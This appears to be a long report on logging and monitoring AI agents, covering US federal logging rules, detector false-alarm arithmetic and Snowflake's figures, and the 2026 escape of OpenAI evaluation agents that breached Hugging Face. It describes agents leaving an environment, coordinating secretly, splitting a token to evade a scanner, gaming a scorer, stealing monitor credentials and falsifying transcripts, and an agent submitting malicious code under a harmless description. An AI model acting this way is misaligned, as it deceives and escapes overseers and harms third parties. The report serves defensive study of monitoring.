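These results are stronger evidence against requiring the top level everywhere than for matching the level to the risk. M-21-31 had tiers, but every agency had to reach EL3 within two years, whatever its systems did. A risk-based scheme with the same deadlines and budgets might also have failed. GAO counted the requirements agencies had met, not the intrusions they had caught, so we can't tell from its figures whether EL3 made anyone safer. GAO recommended that 19 agencies implement the requirements in full,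 and did not conclude that they were excessive. In May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open because the agencies hadn't provided enough evidence to close them.

### What replaced M-21-31

OMB has since moved to the middle view. On 22 May 2026 it rescinded M-21-31 and replaced it with memorandum M-26-14. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) credits the old policy with improving basic capabilities, but says that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use, were "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the logs had become expensive to keep, and agencies needed new tools to make sense of them.

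Each agency must now write a logging plan that accounts for its mission, threats and risks. The plan must support both monitoring events in real time and investigating them afterwards. Under OMB's new scoring, each system gets a level from 0 to 4, set by its weakest element. The agency reports the percentage of its systems at each level, so one low-scoring system no longer lowers the whole agency's rating.

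The minimum retention period is shorter too. Logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, although OMB's scoring table requires only three months of searchable logs at level 3, the level agencies must reach. This saves storage, but an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would lose the earliest evidence of an intrusion that went undiscovered for 18 months.

Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, called the new memo "a practical reset" in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*. CyberScoop reported that another analyst worried OMB might do harm by rescinding the old rules before all the new ones were in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the detailed guidance in August. Agencies must submit their plans by 18 November 2026,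 according to ExecutiveGov, and the level 3 deadline is around July 2027. There are no results yet to compare with GAO's figures for M-21-31.

### What carries over to AI systems

A company with 40 AI systems should record a level for each one, because a single company-wide rating would hide whether the refund agent or the holiday assistant was falling short. Full traces contain long texts, so storing them for every system would probably take a lot of space. Before adopting one level for all its systems, a deployer should measure a week of traces from one system and use the result to estimate the total storage it would need.

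The lists of what to record apply only partly to AI agents. M-26-14 requires logs that show which identity performed an operation, which data it read, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. All of these are useful for an AI agent. Agencies must also be able to determine how an attacker got in. If an agent followed instructions hidden in a product review, they would need the text of the review, which a conventional event log wouldn't contain. M-26-14 discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for improving monitoring, but sets no separate requirements for logging AI agents.

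CISA encourages other government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to use its logging guidance as a benchmark. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* notes that the guidance includes two free assessments, one of which checks whether a logging plan works in practice. A retailer could use that assessment on its AI agents with few changes, because it tests whether the logs are usable and arrive in time.

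### When a rating goes out of date

Matching the level to the risk works only while the rating is right, and an AI system can change much faster than a federal network. Suppose the retailer rates its document-search assistant in January and chooses level 1. In March the supplier adds a button that lets the assistant send emails, and in June it switches to a stronger model. By July the retailer has an agent that reads confidential files and can send them to strangers, but somebody still checks its log just once a day.

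Participants in NIST's workshops described this problem, saying they found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before turning them on. How often to monitor is still an open question for NIST, but a fixed review schedule suits agents poorly because an agent can gain a new tool in an afternoon. By comparison, CISA has to review its guidance at least once a year, and agencies get 120 days after an update to return to level 3.

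The reply is that certain changes should trigger a new rating, whatever the calendar says:

- a new tool or a wider permission;
- a new model, or a new version of the old one;
- a new source of input, such as product reviews or the open web;
- a new group of users, or a large rise in volume;
- a connection to another agent;
- the loss of the person or software that was meant to respond;
- an incident, in the company or at another one with a similar system.

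Software can enforce much of this. The retailer stores each rating with the list of tools, permissions and model versions it was based on. Every night a program compares that list with the agent's actual configuration. If they differ, it alerts the system's owner and switches off any tool that isn't on the list, which gives the owner a reason to do the new rating promptly.

Some changes would still go unnoticed. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and an administrator may widen the permissions of a shared account that the agent uses. New connections between agents are easy to miss because each agent's settings can stay the same. In Microsoft's example of the stolen documents, one agent could read the web and another could send email. Each might seem fairly safe if rated separately, so the retailer has to rate the pair as one system.

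The risk of switching to a stronger model is the hardest to rate, because the list of permissions stays the same. OpenAI's long-running model got around a scanner by splitting a token in two, which took ingenuity but no extra permission. After changing models, the retailer should therefore repeat its planted attacks and read more sessions than usual for a few weeks.

Raising the rating also won't supply records from before the change. If the assistant moves from level 1 to level 4 in July, the detector will have no baseline for about four weeks, so the retailer should leave the email button off until the new level is working. It should also keep somewhat fuller logs than today's rating requires, at least for systems whose suppliers add features often.

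## Whether alarms can be trusted when attacks are rare

If attacks are rare enough, almost every alarm from even a good detector will be false. Suppose the retailer has grown into a marketplace whose agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). On an average day it raises 9.5 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its roughly 1,009 alerts are real. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

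### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Bayes' rule gives the general formula for precision, the share of alerts that are real:

precision = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the base rate (the share of all sessions that are harmful), t is the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. For the marketplace,

0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0094

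Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would almost double it. For half the alerts to be real attacks, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

The same detector would look excellent in a test with many attacks. In Zavrak's dataset, attacked sessions outnumbered harmless ones by about six to one, and with that mix the detector's precision would be 99.8%. Accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly, is also misleading when attacks are rare, because software that never raised an alarm at the marketplace would be 99.99% accurate.

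A buyer should also ask what unit a false positive rate applies to, such as a tool call or a whole session. If a detector judges each tool call separately and wrongly flags one harmless call in a thousand, a session of 20 harmless calls has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a language model reads every flagged session before a person does, and passes on 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. About 29 alerts a day remain, 30% of them real, and staff can check them in under five hours. But the model also discards about one real alert a day, so the two stages together catch 85.5% of attacks.

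The gain is easier to follow in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 0.95/0.01, or 95, which brings them to about 1 to 105. Confirmation by the reviewer multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45, which brings them to about 1 to 2.3.

| Harmful sessions per 100,000 | Precision, detector alone | Precision with the reviewer |
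|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently. In practice, whatever causes the detector to flag a harmless session may also mislead the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless sessions but 30% of the harmless sessions that the detector has already flagged. About 309 alerts then remain, fewer than 3% of them real, and checking them takes 51 hours. Before relying on a second stage, the retailer should test it on sessions that the first stage flagged, because a test on random traffic would miss the higher error rate.

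Precision also determines what the retailer can safely automate. In the earlier example of an attacker taking $250 a minute, automatically ending a session was worthwhile at a precision above about 1.4%. The detector alone is below that threshold, but the two stages together are well above it if their errors are independent. Neither is close to the 85% needed to justify switching off customer service for everyone.

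### An old problem in network security

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson describes how the base-rate fallacy applies to intrusion detection on ordinary computer networks. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In his example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

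He then imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would be real. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson compared published test results with his target and found that the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attacks came close to the target.

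He acknowledged that the frequencies were his own assumptions, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. But the formula doesn't depend on his particular frequencies, so anyone with better figures can use them instead.

Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions despite extensive research on it. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors also do far more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendations, because a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. They also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that traffic is unusual and an analyst's understanding of what it means. They recommended that researchers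 choose a narrow target and study their detectors' errors closely.

Language models have narrowed the semantic gap, because a model can read a flagged session and explain in a sentence what seems wrong. Axelsson assumed that one security officer with other duties would check the alerts, but a model can now read all 1,009 before a person sees any. The base rate has not improved in the same way. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, and a busy agent can produce many steps in one session.

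*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were false. These figures come from test datasets, and the share would be much higher where harm is rare. For example, if 30% of the sessions in a test were harmful, a monitor that caught 90% of them and was wrong in half its alarms would have a false positive rate of about 39%. At the marketplace, it would raise more than 38,000 false alarms a day to find nine attacks.

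### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a data storage and analytics company, has published figures from real use, which are rare. In 2026 it ran a detector over a snapshot of its own staff's agent sessions, looking mainly for people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers then examined 610 flagged sessions, checking the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

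| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case was real. At ten minutes a session, the review would have taken about 102 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case. Snowflake cautions that these figures don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The figures also don't measure how many harmful sessions the detector missed. Without the number of sessions it screened, nobody can calculate its false positive rate.

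Most of the false alarms came from defensive security reviews, permission checks, troubleshooting and other legitimate work that involved the same actions as an attack. An engineer checking whether a server is safe lists the accounts, looks for open connections and tries to reach files that should be off limits, which is much of what an intruder would do. The retailer would have the same problem if it planted attacks to test its refund agent. A test session could match a real attack word for word, and only an approval recorded somewhere else would distinguish them.

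Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a security-testing company, says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an attacker's autonomous agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after an attempt to gain access.

### Adding facts from outside the session

Snowflake later reported on a two-stage version of its detector. A small model screens every session, and a more capable model reassesses the flagged ones using additional facts, such as the person's role and the scope of any authorised testing. Over three weeks, the company tried it on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test its systems by attacking them. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every one of these employees, but it issued no alerts after considering what each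 was allowed to do.

In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled network mapping. One in three is far better than 3.4%, but with only three cases the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The earlier figures also counted sessions rather than people.

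To look for missed cases, three other models independently reviewed every session, and people examined the sessions where the models disagreed. That is a better check than reviewing only the flagged sessions, but it would still miss an attack that all three models considered harmless. Snowflake doesn't say how many missed cases the check found.

The detector now processes about 18,000 of Snowflake's internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. A small team can review that many, but the count doesn't show how many are real attacks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another monitoring system for agents, points out that the rate at which a system blocks or allows requests is not an estimate of its errors. Estimating those requires independently labelled sessions. An outside test would also carry more weight, because Snowflake plans to sell the detector.

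More context doesn't always help. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), giving a language-model judge a window of three steps barely improved its detection rate, to 57.9%, and raised its false positive rate to 47.1%. Snowflake's added context may have helped more because it covered what the person was permitted to do, which seeing more of the agent's steps would not reveal.

Those facts also create a risk, because an employee with permission to test one system could use that permission as cover for attacking another. The record of permission therefore has to name the systems and the dates. The trial with Snowflake's testers showed that authorisation data can suppress false alarms. As reported, it included no planted misuse by an authorised tester, so it did not test whether the detector would still catch it.

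### Baselines and investigation times

Many companies don't have the baseline that an anomaly detector needs. In a 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals said they were not at all effective at establishing normal behaviour for AI agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. The survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

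The answers are self-assessments, and some are hard to reconcile. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people. Yet 76% kept baselines for people's logins, while only about half kept them for AI agents. Abnormal AI also has an interest in the result, because it sells software that learns what is normal for each agent and flags departures. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security teams lack confidence in their baselines, but it doesn't measure how good those baselines are.

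The survey also casts doubt on the assumption that each alert takes ten minutes. Just over half of the respondents said they typically needed at least four hours from detecting an unusual event to finishing the investigation and repairs. The question covered all unusual behaviour, whether or not an AI agent was involved, and the answer includes waiting and repair work that a false alarm wouldn't need. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that a survey by another vendor, Trellix, found an average response time of about eight hours, but this was also for incidents (insider ones), not false alarms.

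A survey by Salt Labs, a vendor's research arm, asked about a task closer to this one. More than six in ten respondents expected to need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Ten minutes per alert is therefore plausible only for a company with full, searchable traces and a reviewer that points to the suspicious steps. If the average were 30 minutes, checking the marketplace's 29 remaining alerts would take 14.5 hours a day and require two people.

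### Alert fatigue

Low precision wastes time and makes people worse at recognising real attacks, because they tend to stop taking alarms seriously after many false ones. This is called alert fatigue. With the detector alone, someone who checks 48 alerts in a shift would see no real attack on almost two shifts in three. If that person starts closing alerts quickly and wrongly dismisses half of the real ones, they will act on fewer than 48% of attacks, even though the detector catches 95%.

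Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms operators will tolerate, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. By that standard, the marketplace's two-stage system would still lose its operators' trust, because 70% of its alerts are false, even though one person could check them all. But the plant operators had to respond to alarms that came with no explanation, and people who receive a readable explanation with links to the evidence may tolerate more errors. Only an experiment with security staff would settle the question.

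An attacker can exploit fatigue. Axelsson repeats advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Against an AI agent, someone could send hundreds of odd but harmless requests for a week and begin the theft once staff had loosened the rules. People also let real warnings pass for reasons other than fatigue. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert about network scanning in June and still let the evaluation continue.

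Studying false alarms is one way to reduce them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. A retailer can record a cause each time staff close an alert, then deal with the most common cause first. If a third of the false alarms come from a weekly security test, the detector can check the test schedule. It should not ignore the testers' accounts, because an intruder could then use one unnoticed.

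*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* proposes automating some of this work. Monitors tend to err towards raising alarms, so the sessions they confidently label safe usually are. A second program trained on those sessions can then search the alarms for similar safe behaviour. However, sessions that cause false alarms are unusual by nature, so the obviously safe ones may not represent them well.

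### Ranking sessions instead of raising alarms

Defenders of noisy detectors reply that precision matters less if the detector scores every session instead of raising alarms, and staff read as many of the highest-scoring sessions as they have time for. This fixes the workload in advance. Suppose the marketplace's staff have five hours a day, enough to read 30 sessions. If they choose sessions at random from all traffic, they will find a harmful one about every 11 months. If they choose at random from the detector's 1,009 alerts, 99% of which are false, they will find one every three or four days, or about 95 times as often.

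The argument is sound but incomplete, because how much staff find depends on the very top of the list. Even with an AUROC of 0.975, which Zavrak's best classifier achieved, a harmful session at the marketplace would on average score below about 2,500 harmless ones. Some attacks might still reach the top 30, but AUROC doesn't measure how many, so a buyer should ask for the number of real cases among the top 30 or 100. Snowflake also found that a model's confidence was a poor substitute for context, which is a reason not to rank by confidence alone.

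Ranking sessions by expected loss is usually better than ranking them by probability of attack. A 1% chance of losing a $100,000 database is an expected loss of $1,000, while a 30% chance of a fraudulent $300 refund is an expected loss of $90. Staff should review the database session first, even though it is much more likely to be harmless. They should also group similar sessions and limit how many places on the list one account can take, or an attacker could fill the day's list with 30 crude decoys.

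A ranked list doesn't show whether the sessions nobody reads contain attacks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends combining automated alerts with regular samples of sessions for experts to inspect. These samples help find common faults, but they can't measure how many attacks are missed when attacks are this rare. If staff read ten unflagged sessions a day, they would find a missed attack about once every 54 years. Planting attacks and counting how many are missed gives at least a partial answer within days.

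A list that staff read in the morning also doesn't stop a refund at midnight. To stop one, the retailer needs signals that are almost never wrong, even if they catch far fewer attacks. The decoy customer account suggested earlier might catch only two of the day's ten attacks, but if it gave one false alarm in a million harmless sessions, about 95% of its alarms would be real. The retailer could reasonably let that signal wake someone or switch off the refund tool, and leave the anomaly scores for staff to review in the morning.

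## Whether live monitoring catches harm in time

A correct alarm can still come too late, or reach someone who decides to do nothing. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. Staff at OpenAI saw the first warning more than six weeks before the breach. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, but the agents may have been inside its systems for as long as 58 hours.

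### The evaluation behind the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safety filters it uses in its products. The agents had no direct internet access and weren't meant to communicate with each other, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on the software server and eventually found a way through it to the internet.

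Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the scale of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In six days at OpenAI, they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or how it investigated the incident, so the account of who noticed what at OpenAI comes mainly from the company.

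### Four ways to miss an attack

Detection can fail in four ways, and each needs a different remedy:

- No signal: logs may record the activity, but no person or program flags it. The remedy is a detector.
- A signal not seen: somebody or something flags the activity, but the warning doesn't reach the people who could act on it. The remedy is better routing.
- A signal not understood: the right people get the warning and misjudge what it means. They need more context, or colleagues with different expertise.
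- No decision to stop: they know enough to act, and let the activity continue. The remedy is a rule about who must stop what, and when.

OpenAI missed six chances before it recognised its own agents on 20 July. It doesn't classify them, and some could arguably be labelled differently.

| Date in 2026 | What there was to notice | What OpenAI did | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 25 May | Agents write files to the software server and, from 12 May, leave messages there | Its report mentions no alert | No signal |
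| 26 May | An internal team sees the messages and forbidden internet access | The evaluations and training continue | Signal not seen |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to an evaluation and let it run | No decision to stop |
| 5 July | The software server fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | It rebuilds the server and resumes evaluations on 7 July | Signal not understood |
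| 8 to 13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Its report mentions no alert | No signal |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system | It asks whether the intruder had reached its own data | Signal not understood |

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better detector would have helped only during the two periods with no signal, which matters to anyone deciding what to buy.

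One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet. On 26 May the breach was still 46 days away. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whom the team had told.

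The on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let an ExploitGym run continue is harder to explain, because they knew that agents in the run were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over that server the day before. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the decision. A likely one is that staff expect agents to hack during a hacking test, so the alert looked like the authorised security work that caused most of Snowflake's false alarms.

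The agents kept working until their activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. This time staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes the agents had used. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways round them. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the later intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The engineers who rebuilt the server probably needed help from someone who studied model behaviour.

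The final missed chance is the most excusable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security research tool, and said the underlying model was unknown. Several laboratories and many criminals could have fitted that description. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It might have identified the system three days sooner if it had quickly searched its evaluation records for Hugging Face's name. By then the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face, but some were still active inside OpenAI.

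Conventional monitoring produced all three alerts that OpenAI received, which concerned the scanning on 27 June, the failed server on 5 July and some unusual account activity on 19 July. None required software designed to monitor language models. A deployer that already has conventional tools should connect its agents' machines to them before buying a specialised detector.

### The alert of 19 July

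OpenAI's response on 19 July shows how much can happen between a good alert and a decision. The times below come from the company's own table of events, in universal time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the software server |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine that the server runs on |
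| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluations |

The first attempt to stop the runs came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents read secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert, which is a reason to keep a monitor's credentials away from the systems it watches.

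Under OpenAI's new escalation rules, staff would have paused the runs at about 13:03 even if they had used both 30-minute limits in full. That is an hour and 40 minutes before the time OpenAI gives for the theft of the secrets. This assumes staff couldn't have shown the alarm to be false, since it was correct.

The alert contained no reference to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's software server, and the same outside account, in its own investigation. Neither company could connect the agents OpenAI had detected to the break-in Hugging Face had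 detected until they shared their findings, nine days after the breach.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face did better with less information. It collects security telemetry from many systems and uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine activity. The system flagged the compromise because several signals fitted together, and a rule on any one of those signals would have missed it.

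The agents made thousands of failed attempts during the attack, and each was a chance to notice them. But these failures also hid the few steps that worked, as Hugging Face explains in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face's staff had to connect weak signals across several systems while the agents were still trying new routes.

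The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, doesn't give the time of the first alert and dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The first breach came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came just under 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, the day it cut off the agents' access. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary summary, the agents carried out about two thirds of the recovered actions over the weekend, with 7,677 on the Saturday and 3,892 on the Sunday.

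Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. If so, part of the problem was that nobody saw the signal promptly, and calling someone on Saturday might have helped more than a better detector.

How much good depends on when the call came. OpenAI's table of events gives times for several stages of the intrusion:

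| Time after the first breach | What the agents had done |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Shared Hugging Face's production credentials with each other |
| 11½ hours | Run their first command on one of its production machines |
| About 19 hours | Gained administrator-level access to a group of machines |
| 37 hours | Copied a private test dataset into OpenAI's environment |
| 44 hours | Copied private source code |

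A response within an hour would have been too late to keep the credentials secret but early enough to prevent almost everything else. A search run on Saturday night and read on Sunday morning could still have saved the source code, but one read on Monday morning would have saved none of it. A useful response to this attack could therefore have taken anywhere from minutes to a day, which is slow enough for people to take part. The deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for people to intervene.

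The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to their tests.

### Rebuilding the attack from logs

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the detail came from the agents' own logs. The agents had used a machine at another company as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from that machine while shutting the agents out. It then matched the logged actions with its own platform records.

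Few victims will have the attacker's own record of the intrusion, because a human attacker working from a rented server doesn't usually leave one behind. Without that record, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own logs, which cover only what reached its systems. The retailer should plan its logging on the assumption that its own records are the only ones it will get.

Language models did most of the reading. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the order of events from the full log, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys, and it reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials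 to another company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI, which turned the filters off for the investigation. A deployer can avoid this delay by choosing a model for the work in advance and testing it on an old incident.

The two investigations disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. Action logs can establish what an intruder took but are weaker evidence of its motive.

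Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the records had gaps:

- The transcripts had start and end times but none for the individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate those, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its machine had been reset. The researchers believe they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
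- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

The agents had also falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain actions that weren't what they appeared to be. The falsifications the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful ones would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts, though the two sources may be using different definitions, because a log can accurately store a tool's reply even when an agent has forged the reply. Either way, the log misleads its reader, and the remedy is an independent second record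 like the one Dai and colleagues tested.

The language models used to read the transcripts also made mistakes. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read. It overlooked much of the data for one chart and reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents they described. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A live monitor built on a language model could make the same mistake, and there would be less time to catch it than the six days Wijk and colleagues had.

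### OpenAI's claim about its new monitors

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning before, but mainly in internal coding work and not in research evaluations.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is consistent with OpenAI's report, which places an escape late on 9 July. The breach came at 04:38 on 11 July, so any alert before 22:38 on 9 July would have preceded it by more than 30 hours.

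The alert would have come in time for Hugging Face, but too late for the agents' first outside victim. The same table of events shows that at 08:30 on 9 July, agents had already run code on a machine rented by another company's customer, which later became their base for the attack. If the escape in the replay was the one late on 9 July, the alert would have gone out roughly half a day after the agents ran that code.

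There is good reason to think the monitors would have noticed something. The agents wrote freely about what they were doing, and many acknowledged that it was outside their task. They tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. More than 50 agents also joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor caught only one in ten agents and its misses were independent, the chance that it would miss all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The misses wouldn't be fully independent, since one monitor reading similar text will tend to make similar mistakes, but many agents are still much easier to detect than one.

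It is less certain that the page would have stopped the attack. OpenAI built and tuned the system after it knew what had happened, and says hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Replaying a known attack also doesn't measure the false alarm rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have produced hundreds of other alerts. On 27 June, staff investigated a genuine alert and let the run continue. The estimate depends as much on the new rule about pausing as on the monitor, and a replay can't test how tired people behave at night. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim because it was outside the scope of their work.

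An incident in September provides better evidence, because nobody knew the outcome beforehand. During training, a model again reached the live internet through a fault in OpenAI's network settings. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In May, a team saw forbidden internet access, but the activity continued for weeks. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, and OpenAI, which reported this one, would not know of any incident its monitors missed.

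### Other cases, and what carries over to products

The closest comparison is Anthropic's three incidents, which it found by searching old transcripts. In the most serious one, the model broke into the same company in four test runs without triggering an alert at Anthropic, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

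In another of the three incidents, a Claude model under evaluation published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. PyPI's security systems, which were not part of the evaluation, detected the package and removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model obtained and used. PyPI had no way to see the evaluation that produced the package.

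| Case | Setting | Start | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI saw it | Testing | 8 July 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July; its own alert on 19 July | 20 July | A security tool, then staff at both companies |
| The same attack, as Hugging Face saw it | Live platform | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | By 13 July as an intrusion; 20 July as OpenAI's agents | A language model sorting security telemetry |
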